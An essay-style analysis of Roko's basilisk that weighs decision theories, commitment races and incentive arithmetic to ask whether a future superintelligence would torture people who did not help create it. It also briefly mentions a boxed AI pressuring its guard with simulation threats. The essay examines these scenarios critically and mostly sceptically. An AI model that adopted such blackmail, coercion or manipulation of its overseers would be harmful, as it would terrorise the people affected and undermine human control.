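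This also weakens the comparison with cooperating copies. An agent that follows a logical decision theory cooperates with a copy because the copy's move depends on the same reasoning as its own. It would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock "cooperates" no matter what the agent does. A donor who gives away her savings after reading a blog post is much like the rock. Her payment does not depend on what the AI eventually does, so the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat.

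Yudkowsky thought that two AIs might be able to rule out bluffing if they knew each other in great detail and were both strongly motivated to cooperate. He saw no reason why a human would put in that much effort to give a blackmailer an incentive, even if one could.

### Whether refusing is rational

Many academic philosophers do not accept the reasoning that leads an FDT agent to refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and that a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you will never be in this position again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive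 blackmail. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because you have already received the threat and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns the same complaint into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that when you know for certain what situation you are in and what each option will bring, you should take the option that is best for you. He argues that FDT breaks this rule in a choice between two open boxes, where it tells you to take the left one even though it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. You could instead pay $100 to take the right box, which is empty. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one, and she makes a mistake only once in a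 trillion trillion cases.

Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, replied that one should judge a policy by the odds before the predictor acted. On those odds, people who always go left save $100 nearly every time and burn to death once in a trillion trillion cases. Somebody looking at the bomb is in that one case, and Demski thinks the policy is still right for her.

The same dispute applies to Bob, although Schwarz and MacAskill are writing about victims and predictors rather than Roko's singleton. Once the singleton exists, it knows what everybody gave and what resources it would need to punish them. By MacAskill's principle, it should leave them alone, just as the person in his example should leave the bomb alone. Punishment is rational only if it is sometimes right to stick to a policy after it has stopped being beneficial, and Demski's standard allows that. So the theories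 that give Alice a reason to refuse even after she has received a threat may also give Bob a reason to carry one out. Someone who rejects those theories can still object that punishing is a waste.

Demski says that updateless decision theory (UDT) is optimal in a clear sense for single-player games, but that this does not cover games with several players. Blackmail involves at least two players. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they do not yet know whether FDT is optimal, or even how to define optimality formally. They claim that it does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what an agent does and not on how it decides, but they admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely either. Nobody has proved that logical decision theories resist blackmail in general, or that they give in to it.

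In June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argued that adopting FDT can leave a person worse off, for instance if a government tortured everybody who believed in it. A commenter replied that one can invent a world that mistreats the followers of any theory, and that FDT's defenders only claim that it wins in fair problems. An AI that tortured people for having understood the basilisk, no matter what they then did, would pose an unfair problem of this kind. No decision theory would protect them, and because the punishment wouldn't depend on what they did, the AI would gain nothing by threatening them.

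In July, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* described LessWrong's theorists and academic philosophers as stuck, with each side unwilling to give up its intuitions. Its author thinks they can resolve the impasse by recognising that they are trying to do different things.

MacAskill had drawn a similar distinction seven years earlier. He accepts that it can be good to be the sort of person who does not give in to blackmail, even if giving in would be the right act once the threat has arrived. Schwarz adds that a person doesn't need a new decision theory to become someone who refuses. A vengeful CDT agent, who would rather see the blackmailer exposed than keep his own secret, will also refuse, and blackmailers will learn to avoid him. For Alice, this agreement matters more than the dispute about rationality, because Bob's decision depends on whether she will pay.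 He has as little reason to threaten a stubborn person who has never heard of Newcomb's problem as he has to threaten a convinced follower of FDT.

### Two agents who each want to commit first

Alice's policy of refusing works if Bob takes it into account before he chooses his own, but he might not. If he first commits to punishing anyone who does not pay, and Alice discovers this, she loses $100 if she pays and $1,000 if she refuses. If Alice commits to refusing first, Bob loses $5 if he punishes her and nothing if he gives up, so each would prefer that the other adapt.

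In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called the general difficulty a commitment race. He was concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether someone's past malice produced their options. Such an agent gives way to anyone who has already committed, so it wants to commit first. Kokotajlo warns that agents who commit too soon can cause disasters. In the example of Alice and Bob, if both have committed, Bob spends $5 on punishing Alice, she suffers the equivalent of a $1,000 loss, and neither gets anything in return.

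Alice lives before Bob, the future AI, but that doesn't guarantee that she can commit to refusing before he commits to punishing. Each acts on a prediction of the other, and Bob can adopt a policy before he looks at any record of what people did. An updateless agent chooses its policy from its starting assumptions, so it may stick with punishing if it initially assumed that many people would give in to the threat.

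With the figures in the table, Bob profits from applying one policy to everybody as long as more than one person in 21 pays. If a fraction *y* of them pay, he gains 100*y* dollars per person from payments and spends 5(1 − *y*) on punishments. Those who refuse are still punished. Refusing would protect them only if Bob predicted each person separately and threatened only those who would give in, as the mechanical blackmailer does. Roko's wording, in which the singleton has precommitted to punish "all potential donors" who fall short, suggests a single policy for everyone.

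In response to commitment races, Yudkowsky argues that a sane agent should not change its behavior merely because someone else has made a commitment. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which two people can share $10 if they agree on the split and get nothing if they do not. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair, so if the other player announces that he will accept nothing less than $6, Yudkowsky agrees with a probability slightly less than 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than $5 (5/6 × $6) and gains nothing by demanding more. If he demanded $8, the matching probability would be just under 5/8.

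This is gentler than always refusing, because the two players still reach a deal in most cases. Faced with the $6 demand, however, Yudkowsky averages about $3.33 instead of $5, and just over a sixth of the time neither player gets any of the $10. He accepts these losses so that nobody has a reason to make unfair demands of him.

Yudkowsky was writing about commitment races in general and did not apply this rule to Roko's Basilisk. For Alice, the rule means almost always refusing to pay. Bob would get nothing from her without his threat, so she should make sure that he gains nothing on average by making it. If she pays with a probability of just under one in 21, his expected gain from her payment is slightly less than his expected spending on punishment. A superintelligence might need almost no resources to punish one person, compared with what a donation is worth to it, and the probability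 of paying would then be almost zero.

The rule depends on knowing what each side would be entitled to if nobody made any threats. In the ultimatum game, an equal split is an obvious candidate, though a player who sincerely believed he deserved $6 would think Yudkowsky was the unreasonable one. The baseline is harder to define for a superintelligence. Suppose an AI revives the dead, but only those who had donated to it. This is an offer if everyone would otherwise stay dead, but a threat to withhold something if a kinder AI would otherwise have revived everyone. In 2010 Yudkowsky advised making every beneficial acausal trade and ignoring all blackmail, but someone trying to follow this advice would not know what to do here. Roko's scenario is easier to classify, because a living hell is worse than either alternative.

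Some people expect a superintelligence to be too clever to get caught in a commitment race. Kokotajlo has said that he hopes so, but that it is not obvious to him. In 2025 a LessWrong user proposed a solution in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). The user argued that an agent could avoid being influenced by another if it did not simulate the other until it had made its own commitment. By 16 April the user had found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. This left a more modest claim, that when the two sides' commitments overlap a little, the method keeps a small conflict from growing into a disaster.

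### Whether a good AI would torture anyone

Roko's singleton was supposed to be benevolent and to pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which gives its supporters a reason not to fear it even if it could gain from punishing. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would not torture them because torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values. He would not call an AI that used either utilitarian, let alone friendly.

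Roko argued that a utilitarian AI would carry out the punishment for the greater good. Suppose that the threat reaches a thousand donors, that half of them give enough to be spared, and that their money brings the AI about one day sooner. At 150,000 deaths a day, the AI would save 300 lives for each of the other 500 people, whom it tortures. Many utilitarians would find it hard to reject that trade on arithmetic alone, although they might if the torture lasted for billions of years. The ratio could also be far worse, because nobody knows how much sooner a donation would bring the AI about.

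By the time the torture begins, the singleton has already saved the 150,000 people, and sparing the 500 would not endanger them. A utilitarian AI that considers only the consequences of its acts from then on would have no reason to torture the 500, because they would suffer and nobody would benefit. A utilitarian AI would carry out the punishment only if it also stuck to policies after they had stopped doing any good. Roko recognised this, and wrote of what CEV might do "if it were an acausal decision-maker".

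Benevolence also makes the policy much more expensive. The selfish Bob in the table counts only the $5 he spends on punishing someone. A benevolent Bob also counts the harm to his victim, which brings the cost to $1,005. If he too adopts a single policy for everyone, the threat is worth making only if more than nine people in ten pay, compared with one in 21 for the selfish Bob. This is true even if he ignores what people lose by paying. The threshold would be much lower only if each payment were worth far more than $100, which Roko could argue if each one saved hundreds of lives.

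Even on Roko's own terms, punishing many of the people the policy covers would be pointless. A donor who had never imagined that an AI might punish her could not have given more because of the threat, so a benevolent AI would have no reason to include her. CEV also differs from utilitarianism. An AI that pursued CEV would behave like a utilitarian only if people would want it to if they knew more and had thought further, and they might well want a rule against torturing anyone to increase total welfare.

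Yudkowsky has suggested that careful agents might favour such a rule because they would not want to live in a world where agents normally bargain by threatening to bring about whatever the other side most wants to avoid. He holds that they should therefore oppose anybody who makes such threats. He was writing about commitment races in general, as he was in his answer to the ultimatum game. An AI that took the same view would refuse to make threats of torture, as well as refusing to give in to them.

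None of this would restrain an AI that did not care about human beings. But threatening people could also turn them against building the AI. The threat was supposed to make people who foresaw it give more money to bring the AI about. Roko foresaw it and concluded that nobody should build an AI of that kind. If enough people reacted as he did, a policy of punishing donors would delay or prevent the AI, so an AI that wanted to exist sooner would have a reason not to adopt that policy.

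## Does the threat depend on knowing, on detailed modelling or on belief?

Even if a future AI would carry out its threat, threatening someone is worthwhile only if it changes what they do. Most people who have heard of Roko's Basilisk would behave the same way with or without the threat, so knowing about it gives the AI no reason to punish them. The people worth threatening are those who would help because of the threat. Others are in danger only if the AI can't tell them apart from those people, or doesn't try.

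### Whom the AI would gain by threatening

An AI that threatens a group of people gains whatever extra help the threat produces. In return it has to punish everyone in the group who doesn't help. The threat therefore pays only if

extra helpers × value of each > people punished × cost of each.

A researcher who would have spent her career building the AI anyway is not an extra helper, because the threat did not recruit her.

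People who have never heard of the threat add nothing to the left side. If the AI included ten thousand of them in its threat, it would have ten thousand more people to punish and no more helpers. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post written after the ban ended, makes the same point about Roko's own view, saying that if no one finds out about the basilisk, it can't blackmail anyone. People who know the argument but think it false add nothing either, nor do people who believe it but would refuse to give in.

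According to Freethought Blogs, the basilisk threatens only people who both know about it and believe in it, because a friendly AI would punish people only if doing so affected their behaviour. The blog contrasts this with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to live as a Christian in case God exists. Pascal's argument is meant for everyone, whether or not they accept it, while Roko's threat can apply only to people who already accept several unusual ideas.

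Some made-up numbers illustrate the condition. Of 1,000 people who know the argument, 10 believe it, and 5 of those help the AI because of it. The AI loses 1 unit for each person it punishes.

| | A helper is worth 100 | A helper is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI threatens all 1,000 who know** | Gains 500, spends 995 | Gains 1,000, spends 995 |
| **The AI threatens only the 10 believers** | Gains 500, spends 5 | Gains 1,000, spends 5 |

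If a helper is worth 100 units to the AI, it loses 495 units by threatening everyone who knows the argument and gains 495 by threatening only the believers. The broader threat breaks even when a helper is worth 199. At 200, the AI gains 5 from the broader threat, but would gain 995 by threatening only the believers. People who know the argument but don't believe it are therefore at risk only if the AI cannot or does not single out the believers.

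The five believers who refuse are in a similar position. An AI that could predict exactly who would give in would threaten only the other five believers, get all its helpers and punish nobody. In this simple model, the AI punishes people only because it has grouped them with others who yield to threats.

These figures fit a selfish AI. A benevolent AI would also count its victims' suffering, which might raise its loss per punishment from 1 to 200. Threatening even the ten believers would then lose it 1,000, while the help it gained, at 100 per helper, would be worth only 500.

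How well an AI could identify believers depends partly on whether they were still alive. For living people, it might rely on donations, posts and browsing histories, which are imperfect evidence of belief. Someone who laughed at the basilisk may have visited the same pages as someone who panicked about it. Suppose the AI mistakes 10% of the 990 unbelievers for believers. It will punish 99 of them along with the five believers who refuse, using 104 units to gain 500. If each helper is worth 100 units, the policy yields a net gain until the AI misclassifies half the unbelievers. The AI would still prefer to make fewer mistakes, but an unbeliever has some reason to worry about a careless one.

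If the person has died, the AI needs a copy of her, and a copy good enough to count as her would include her opinion of the basilisk. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* uses a similar argument to reassure people who would refuse to give in. If the AI's simulation of you does not show that you would refuse, it is either too poor to support any conclusion about you or too unlike you to be you. Likewise, an AI that could accurately recreate a dead unbeliever would know that it had nothing to gain by threatening her.

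### The case that knowing is enough

In some descriptions of the threat, being at risk nevertheless depends on awareness. According to Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, people put themselves at risk if they are "aware of this possibility" and try to align AI with human purposes or advise caution, instead of working to create it as quickly as possible. The essay calls the scenario unlikely, but notes that dictatorial governments don't tend to be kind to people who tried to keep them from existing.

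Dictators punish old opponents partly to frighten everybody else, and a singleton would not need to. It might still want revenge, and then it would not matter whether its victims had believed in it. That would be a different threat from Roko's, and we would need another reason to expect an AI to be vengeful.

A better argument is that exempting disbelievers would give people a reason to stop believing. A frightened reader could protect herself by talking herself out of the idea, and the AI would lose her help. An AI that chose its policy in advance might therefore punish disbelievers too.

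In the worked example, suppose that *k* of the five helpers would stop believing and keep their money if the AI exempted disbelievers. Threatening everyone who knows the argument would retain those *k* helpers, but the AI would have to punish 990 more people. The broader threat is therefore better than the narrow one only if *k* times the value of a helper is more than 990. If each helper is worth 100, this can't happen, because all five together are worth only 500. At 200 each, all five would have to stop believing, and at 1,000 each, losing one is enough.

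So the argument is strongest for an AI that loses very little by punishing people compared with the help it stands to gain. This might be true of a selfish superintelligence, which could simulate a person using almost none of its resources. It is harder to believe of a benevolent one, which would regard the torture of 990 people as terrible in itself.

Even a selfish AI has little reason to punish honest disbelief. Someone who thinks the whole story is nonsense will not change her mind on hearing that the AI also punishes disbelievers. This threat influences only people worried enough to look for a way out. If the AI can recognise these people, it can punish them for deceiving themselves and leave sincere disbelievers alone. The argument therefore extends the danger to people who half believe and are trying not to, and to sincere disbelievers only if the AI can't tell the two groups apart.

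*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that a reader who has gone deeply enough into the subject may have crossed a "logical event horizon", after which trying to return to ignorance, or pretending to, only makes matters worse. The post is meant for readers who have lost confidence that they can safely ignore the basilisk, not for people who have successfully committed themselves to refusing such threats. It doesn't show that somebody who has skimmed an encyclopedia entry is in danger.

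An argument in the same post could extend the threat to a wider group. The post's author thinks the reasoning behind the basilisk must apply to everyone in a position to consider it, because that reasoning is simple and general. Some of these people are deeply worried and seem likely to act on their fears, so a calm reader cannot expect to escape just by declaring that she belongs to a different group.

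A reader can't escape the threat just by saying she is different from other readers, but she may really be different. The AI's incentive depends on how a person responds to the threat, and people who have considered the same argument respond in different ways. Similarly, a shop may send a discount code to all its former customers because it can't tell which of them the offer will tempt. If it could tell, it wouldn't waste the discount on people who were never coming back, even though everyone on the list had read the same offer. Treating all readers of Roko's argument as one group makes sense only for an AI that finds it difficult to tell them apart or needs a lot of resources to do so.

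### A comparison with religious ignorance

Christians have long argued about whether people who never heard their message could be condemned for not accepting it. In *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), the American writer Annie Dillard retells a story she had read about an Inuit hunter and a missionary priest. The hunter asks whether he would have gone to hell if he had not known about God and sin. When the priest says no, the hunter asks why the priest told him.

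The commenters who complained that Roko had made them targets were raising the hunter's objection. If ignorance is an excuse, telling people about the threat seems to harm them.

Catholic theologians call ignorance invincible when a person could not have overcome it by any reasonable effort. Thomas Aquinas held in the *Summa Theologiae* that such ignorance is not a sin. In 1863 Pope Pius IX taught that people invincibly ignorant of the Catholic faith could reach eternal life if they kept the natural law and were ready to obey God, but that people who stubbornly opposed the Church could not. In Luke's Gospel, a servant who knew what his master wanted and did not do it is beaten severely, while a servant who did not know is beaten lightly. Some of Roko's readers feared that the AI would likewise punish them severely for knowing what it wanted and not doing it.

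Aquinas was less forgiving of people who deliberately stay ignorant so that they can sin more freely. He thought this made their guilt worse, because they had chosen their ignorance. An AI that punished people for talking themselves out of believing in the basilisk would be making a similar distinction.

The religious doctrines, however, are about guilt, while Roko's threat is about incentives. A theologian can hold that a man who hears the truth and rejects it deserves punishment, even if the prospect of punishment could never have changed his mind. The AI has no such reason to punish an unbeliever. If he was never going to help, it gains no more by punishing him than by punishing someone who never heard of it. Telling him about the basilisk therefore puts him in the hunter's position only if he also comes to believe in it.

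The priest could also answer that he is bringing the hunter something of great value, and that this makes up for any danger that comes with knowing about sin. Roko had no such answer for his readers, who learned only that something might hurt them.

### How much a person would have to know about the AI

The worked example counted all five believers who helped as a gain from punishing. This overstates the gain, because the AI gains nothing by punishing if they would have helped anyway. Its decision to punish brought in their help only if they could tell that it would punish and would have kept their money had they seen that it would not.

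Let *p* be the chance that a person predicts punishment when the AI will punish, and *q* the chance that she predicts it when the AI will not. If five people will help only when they predict punishment, an AI that punishes gains on average 5 × (*p* − *q*) more helpers than one that does not. Alice, who could read Bob's source code, had a *p* of 1 and a *q* of 0. Someone who believes a blog post has the same chance of predicting punishment in both cases, because the post would contain the same words whatever the AI was going to do. For her, *p* − *q* is zero, so the AI has no reason to punish her, however firmly she believes the post.

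A summary of Roko's argument is not a model of the AI's decision procedure, because a model's predictions have to depend on the thing it models. A weather forecaster's model uses measurements of pressure and wind, so it gives different answers before a storm and before a fine day. Someone who trusts a proverb that it always rains on a Monday may be right about next Monday, but the weather has had no influence on her belief. The basilisk's believers have no measurements of the AI, so their belief is closer to the proverb than to the forecast.

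Yudkowsky gave a related reason in 2014 for thinking that nobody on Earth knew enough to become a target. In a comment quoted on the Alignment Forum's page, he notes that TDT recommends cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma only if you know certain things about the other player, even when both players want to cooperate. A victim of blackmail would need similar knowledge to bring about an outcome she didn't want.

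In this example, the knowledge does not have to be very detailed. Suppose that the five people can predict the AI only slightly better than by guessing, with a *p* of 0.6 and a *q* of 0.4. By punishing, the AI gains one extra helper on average, worth 100 units. Three of the ten believers will help, and the AI loses 7 units by punishing the other seven, so the threat still benefits it. With these figures, a difference between *p* and *q* of about 1.5 percentage points would be enough, and the difference could be even smaller if the AI lost almost nothing by punishing people.

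Rough prediction is also enough in Newcomb's problem, where taking one box pays more on average if Omega is right slightly more than half the time. But Omega only has to predict the player, who already knows the rule by which Omega fills the boxes. In Roko's scenario, the human has to work out the AI's rule for herself, and even if a superintelligence is very good at predicting people, that doesn't help her do it.

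If slight accuracy is enough for the threat to work, Yudkowsky's confidence in 2014 has to rest on the view that humans currently have no ability, rather than poor ability, to tell AIs that would punish from AIs that would not. His 2010 warning against thinking about blackmailers "in sufficient detail" also becomes easier to understand, since nobody could be sure how much detail was sufficient.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* gives the most direct reply to him. It argues that a person can ignore the vast majority of a superintelligence's mind, which has no bearing on whether to torture a human. The short argument for the basilisk contains everything the decision depends on, and people can follow it. In the same way, you can predict that a pocket calculator will show 56 when somebody enters 7 × 8 without knowing anything about its circuits, because you and the calculator both work out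 the same product.

This would be a good reply if people knew that the AI was going to work through the argument and act on its conclusion. You can predict the calculator because you know that it multiplies. The post's working definition of the basilisk requires that no countervailing reasons stop the AI from adopting the policy. The post then discusses many possible countervailing reasons, including conflict with friendlier superintelligences, norms that powerful agents might follow without ever communicating, and objective moral truths. It leaves open how much weight a superintelligence would give to most of them. If any of them could change the AI's decision, the short argument leaves out something the decision depends on. A person who has followed the argument knows only what an AI would do if nothing else affected its choice, not what any actual AI will do.

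The same post describes how an AI could follow the reasoning without acting on it. The AI might simulate, in a sealed-off part of its mind, a human concluding that the AI should torture people, and then discard the conclusion. If it can do this, the person who thought torture would make sense for it was mistaken. The author doubts that a basilisk could keep its own thinking separate from the simulated human's, since even the simple idea of torturing humans might be logically connected to a human's having the same idea. But he offers this connection as a possibility, and a person would need to know that it existed before she could use her own reasoning to predict the AI's.

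People can predict one another without anything like source code. In the comments on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one participant argues that evolution has given humans a weak form of source-code sharing. Our faces and voices reveal some of our feelings and character, partly against our will, and this allows some people to trust each other even when betrayal would have no bad consequences. Another participant thinks this confuses correlation with causation, and that defecting is always best in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Whoever is right, these signals come from people we can observe, so an AI that nobody has built can't provide them.

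Similarity could take the place of observation. In one version of the donation game that Oesterheld describes, the organiser tells the twenty players that they think in similar ways about strange decision problems. They don't need to know the details of one another's minds, because each can treat her own choice as evidence of what the others will do. But the players have the organiser's word that they are alike, and nobody can give a donor the same assurance about a future superintelligence. Oesterheld also notes that people usually have other evidence about how someone will behave, which makes their own choices less informative. An AI looking back at a donor would have such evidence in the record of what she gave.

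Another commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* separates the AI that may one day exist from the "low-fidelity mental model" of it in his own head. That model isn't clever enough to fool him, even though the real AI might be able to fool anybody it met. For the threat to work, the AI has to convince people that it isn't bluffing, and knowing that it uses TDT would not settle that. Somebody replied that the AI would have to convince people who lived before it existed. That is harder, because it can't send them evidence and has to depend on what they can discover for themselves.

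A person's belief that the AI will punish her therefore gives it a reason to do so only if she would not have believed this about an AI that was going to leave her alone. A future theorist who could work out how superintelligences make decisions might meet this condition, but the AI would still gain little by targeting her if she had also decided to refuse its demands.

### What a believer has to believe

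The threat can sway someone who expects to die before the AI arrives only if she thinks it possible that the AI will exist, that it will punish her for not helping, and that what happens to a copy of her happens to her. She must take all three seriously enough to change what she does, though she needn't be certain of any. Many people accept one or two. In the worked example, 100 of the 1,000 people who know the argument might expect a superintelligence, 30 of those might think it would punish people, and only 10 of the 30 might regard the copy as themselves.

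The first of these beliefs has to be about an AI that cares who supported its construction. Someone may expect machines far more intelligent than people and still think that none will care about this. The threat also depends on what she expects other people to do. A donor who thinks that such an AI will exist only if many frightened people pay for it, and that hardly anyone will, can reasonably conclude that she has nothing to fear. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that would be built anyway and wants only to exist sooner.

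Detailed modelling would mainly affect the second belief, that such an AI would punish people. A person who could examine the AI's decision procedure and see that it led to punishment could hardly doubt it. She might still doubt that anyone would build the AI, or refuse to regard a copy of her as herself.

People disagree about copies partly because they hold different views of identity, however much they know about AI. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the view Yudkowsky favours seems to have originated on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s, in discussions of a world in which people could duplicate minds. *Roko's basilisk* objects that a copy being tortured is by definition experiencing something different from the original, so it may no longer count as a copy. A supporter of the view might answer that people also remain themselves through experiences they would not have had if they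 had chosen differently.

The Freethought Blogs piece goes further the other way. Its writer does not think he is the same person even as his own future self. He regards selfishness on behalf of that future self as irrational on some level but psychologically necessary, and finds selfishness on behalf of a "fantastical future clone" merely baffling. One commenter ranks his clones below everybody else in the world except "Hitler-types", and says an AI would do much better to threaten his family and friends. Another once asked some friends what they would do if they could clone themselves. One would have tried to kill the clone immediately, and another wanted three more of himself so that they could play bridge.

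These people may know the argument well and may even think that the AI will come, but a threat to their copies could move them only through ordinary compassion. That would be a weaker motive for most people, since they do not give away all their income to help the many living strangers they know are suffering.

Owlmirror, a third commenter on the blog, raised a problem for Roko's benevolent AI that remains even if a copy of you is you. The AI was supposed to need building soon because people die every day whom it could have saved. But if it can accurately recreate the dead, it can also bring back everyone who died before it was built, so their deaths are no reason to frighten donors into giving more. If it can't, it can torture only a stranger who has your name and some of your history.

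Owlmirror then raised a case between these two, in which the AI can make accurate copies only from living or preserved brains. The AI would have a reason to hurry, because it could not recover most of the dead, but it could not punish them either. A donor would be in danger only if she were still alive when the AI arrived or had arranged to have her brain preserved. This objection doesn't apply to the selfish AI of later versions, which wants to exist for its own sake and does not care how many people die first.

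If the donor is still alive, the threat doesn't depend on her believing anything about copies, because the AI can punish her directly. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a hypothetical AI that originates on the same planet as the people thinking about it, within a few decades of their thinking about it. A young reader who expected such an AI could reject all of Yudkowsky's views on personal identity and still be afraid.

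Other people replace the belief that a copy of you is you with the thought that you may already be the copy. Edge's essay suggests that this world might be a simulation for torturing people who did not help the AI come into existence earlier. Armstrong's boxed AI used the same thought on its guard, and a commenter on Freethought Blogs explains how it could influence a donor. If you are a simulation and you decide to help, the original, who thinks exactly as you do, will have decided to help too, and the AI will have no reason to torture you. But a simulated donor cannot hasten the creation of an AI that already exists, so she has a reason to give only if she also believes that her choice settles what the original did.

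## Do rival threats and small probabilities undo the argument?

A person can doubt all of these beliefs and still hesitate to ignore the threat, because the punishment would be so terrible. Suppose a reader sees a one-in-a-million chance that a future AI will torture her for a billion years unless she helps it. She thinks giving away all her spare income for life would be about as bad as one year of the torture.

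She compares her options by expected value, multiplying how bad each outcome is by its probability. Refusing leads to 1,000 years of torture on average, and helping is as bad as one year of torture. So it seems she should help, although she is almost certain that nothing would happen to her if she didn't. Refusing is better only if she puts the probability below one in a billion. At Roko's figure of about one in 500, refusing would lead to an average of two million years of torture.

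This calculation leaves something out. If *r* is the chance of punishment when she refuses and *h* is the chance when she helps, then helping is better only if

(*r* − *h*) × harm of the punishment > cost of helping.

The example assumed that *h* was zero. If some other AI might punish her for helping, it isn't.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Pascal argued that someone who lives as a believer risks a finite amount for the chance of infinite happiness. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it doesn't matter how unlikely God is. Like Pascal's wager, Roko's threat gives a doubter a reason to act based on the size of the stakes rather than the evidence.

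But a billion years of torture is finite, so the probability matters. If the reader lowered her estimate to one in a trillion, refusing would mean less than nine hours of torture on average, and she should keep her money.

Pascal's God also wants faith. Pascal advised people who could not believe to take holy water and have masses said, in the hope that belief would follow. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* lists a standard objection that there is something morally objectionable about believing in God for the expected benefit. This objection doesn't apply to the basilisk, because the AI wants money or work. Belief earns no credit without a contribution, and a donor who gives everything has nothing to fear from the AI even if they give for other reasons and think the story is nonsense.

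The most important difference is that Roko's AI would punish people only because the prospect of punishment brought in help, whereas Pascal's God does not decide whom to save based on how people respond to the wager. The reader's one-in-a-million chance therefore depends partly on how people like her react to threats, unlike the chance of rain tomorrow.

Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky posed in 2007, is closer to Roko's threat. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill a finite number of people, but one with too many digits for anyone to write out. He can name such a number with a few symbols, so he can increase the threat much faster than his victim can reasonably lower her estimate of the probability that he is telling the truth. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon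 talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising larger and larger rewards. Anyone who pays such a mugger can expect others to try the same thing.

The billion years in the example are rather like the mugger's number, because Roko did not say how long his "living hell" would last, and later writers could freely add the billions of years. Unlike the mugger, who is present and can say what he wants, the AI has sent no message. A frightened reader can answer that she should still give Roko's threat a much higher probability than the mugger's, because many people expect a superintelligence, while she has no reason to expect a stranger to have magic powers.

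### Rival AIs

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a "God of Atheism" who hides from the world to test people's scepticism and forever tortures anyone who believes in him anyway. William Lycan and George Schlesinger, whom Philosophy Now mentions among the wager's defenders, replied that a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than the alternatives and so deserves a higher probability.

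A LessWrong post, *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, applies the objection to AI. Even if you make a deal with one AI, another might punish you for it. An AI with different goals might punish people who had helped Roko's AI, because their help had made its existence less likely. An AI that wanted to discourage blackmail might punish everyone who had given in to it. People might also build an AI to prevent Roko's from existing. That would lower *r*, but it would raise *h* only if the new AI also punished people who had helped Roko's.

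Some of the alternatives make helping more attractive. For example, a commenter on LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* asks about an AI that helps anyone who tried to create it and does nothing to anyone else.

In Pascal's wager, if a rival god has any nonzero probability, both choices carry an infinite expected loss, and one infinity can't be subtracted from the other. With finite punishments, the reader can do the subtraction, but the result is very sensitive to her estimates. In this table, Roko's AI still has a one-in-a-million chance of punishing her for refusing, and every punishment lasts a billion years.

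| Chance that a rival punishes her for helping | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of helping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 years | 1 year |
| 0.9 in a million | 1,000 years | 901 years |
| 1.1 in a million | 1,000 years | 1,101 years |

The threats cancel only if the two probabilities are equal to within about one in a billion. Any larger difference outweighs everything else in her life. Yudkowsky saw the same difficulty in Pascal's mugging, where an AI that calculated strictly would act on whatever tiny difference was left over. The possibility of rivals is therefore not enough to justify refusing. But justifying help requires knowing which probability is larger, and the second and third rows differ by only one chance in five million.

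### Whether wanting to exist breaks the tie

Defenders of the threat reply that the probabilities are not equal. Existing is useful for almost any goal, so most AIs would want to exist. According to *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, Roko's original AI tortures people in order to be created earlier and in more worlds. The God of Atheism's motive, by contrast, seems to have been made up for the objection. Someone who can't predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will usually give up a pawn before a queen. Similarly, we might predict that an AI will want to exist even if we know little else about it.

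A commenter on *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* gives this reply some support. The commenter argues that people will build future AIs to do useful things, not draw them at random from all possible minds, and that a random mind would almost certainly do nothing useful. Even an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips began as a machine for making paperclips. The commenter concludes that many-gods arguments do not work automatically, but adds that this was a general point about AI and that the objection might still succeed against the basilisk.

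The reply shows that we can't assume the probabilities are equal, but it doesn't show that helping is safer. The rivals also want to exist, so if two AIs can't both exist, the second has the same motive to punish people who help the first as the first has to punish people who don't.

To get around this, the post considers a donation to AI research in general, which might benefit every possible AI. But Roko's singleton wanted money for reducing existential risk. Some of that money would go towards preventing AIs that care nothing for humans, including the selfish AI of later versions of the argument. The same donation could therefore satisfy Roko's AI and give the selfish one a grievance. Funding faster AI research instead might please the selfish AI but make Roko's less likely.

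Wanting to exist also gives an AI no reason to punish people who cannot tell whether it would really punish them. This is equally true of an AI that would punish helpers. So this motive, which was supposed to make Roko's AI more likely than its rivals, gives none of them much reason to torture people alive today.

Far more people have heard of Roko's AI than of any rival, which gives his version a slight advantage. But its fame does not make people more likely to build that AI rather than another, or help them find out whether it would carry out the threat.

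The least plausible rival may be the one that punishes people for giving in to blackmail. *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky's imagined rule for dealing with agents that threaten torture, which is to destroy them but not to retaliate in kind. An AI that followed this rule would make Roko's threat less likely, but it would have no reason to torture the blackmailer's victims, so it would not make complying dangerous.

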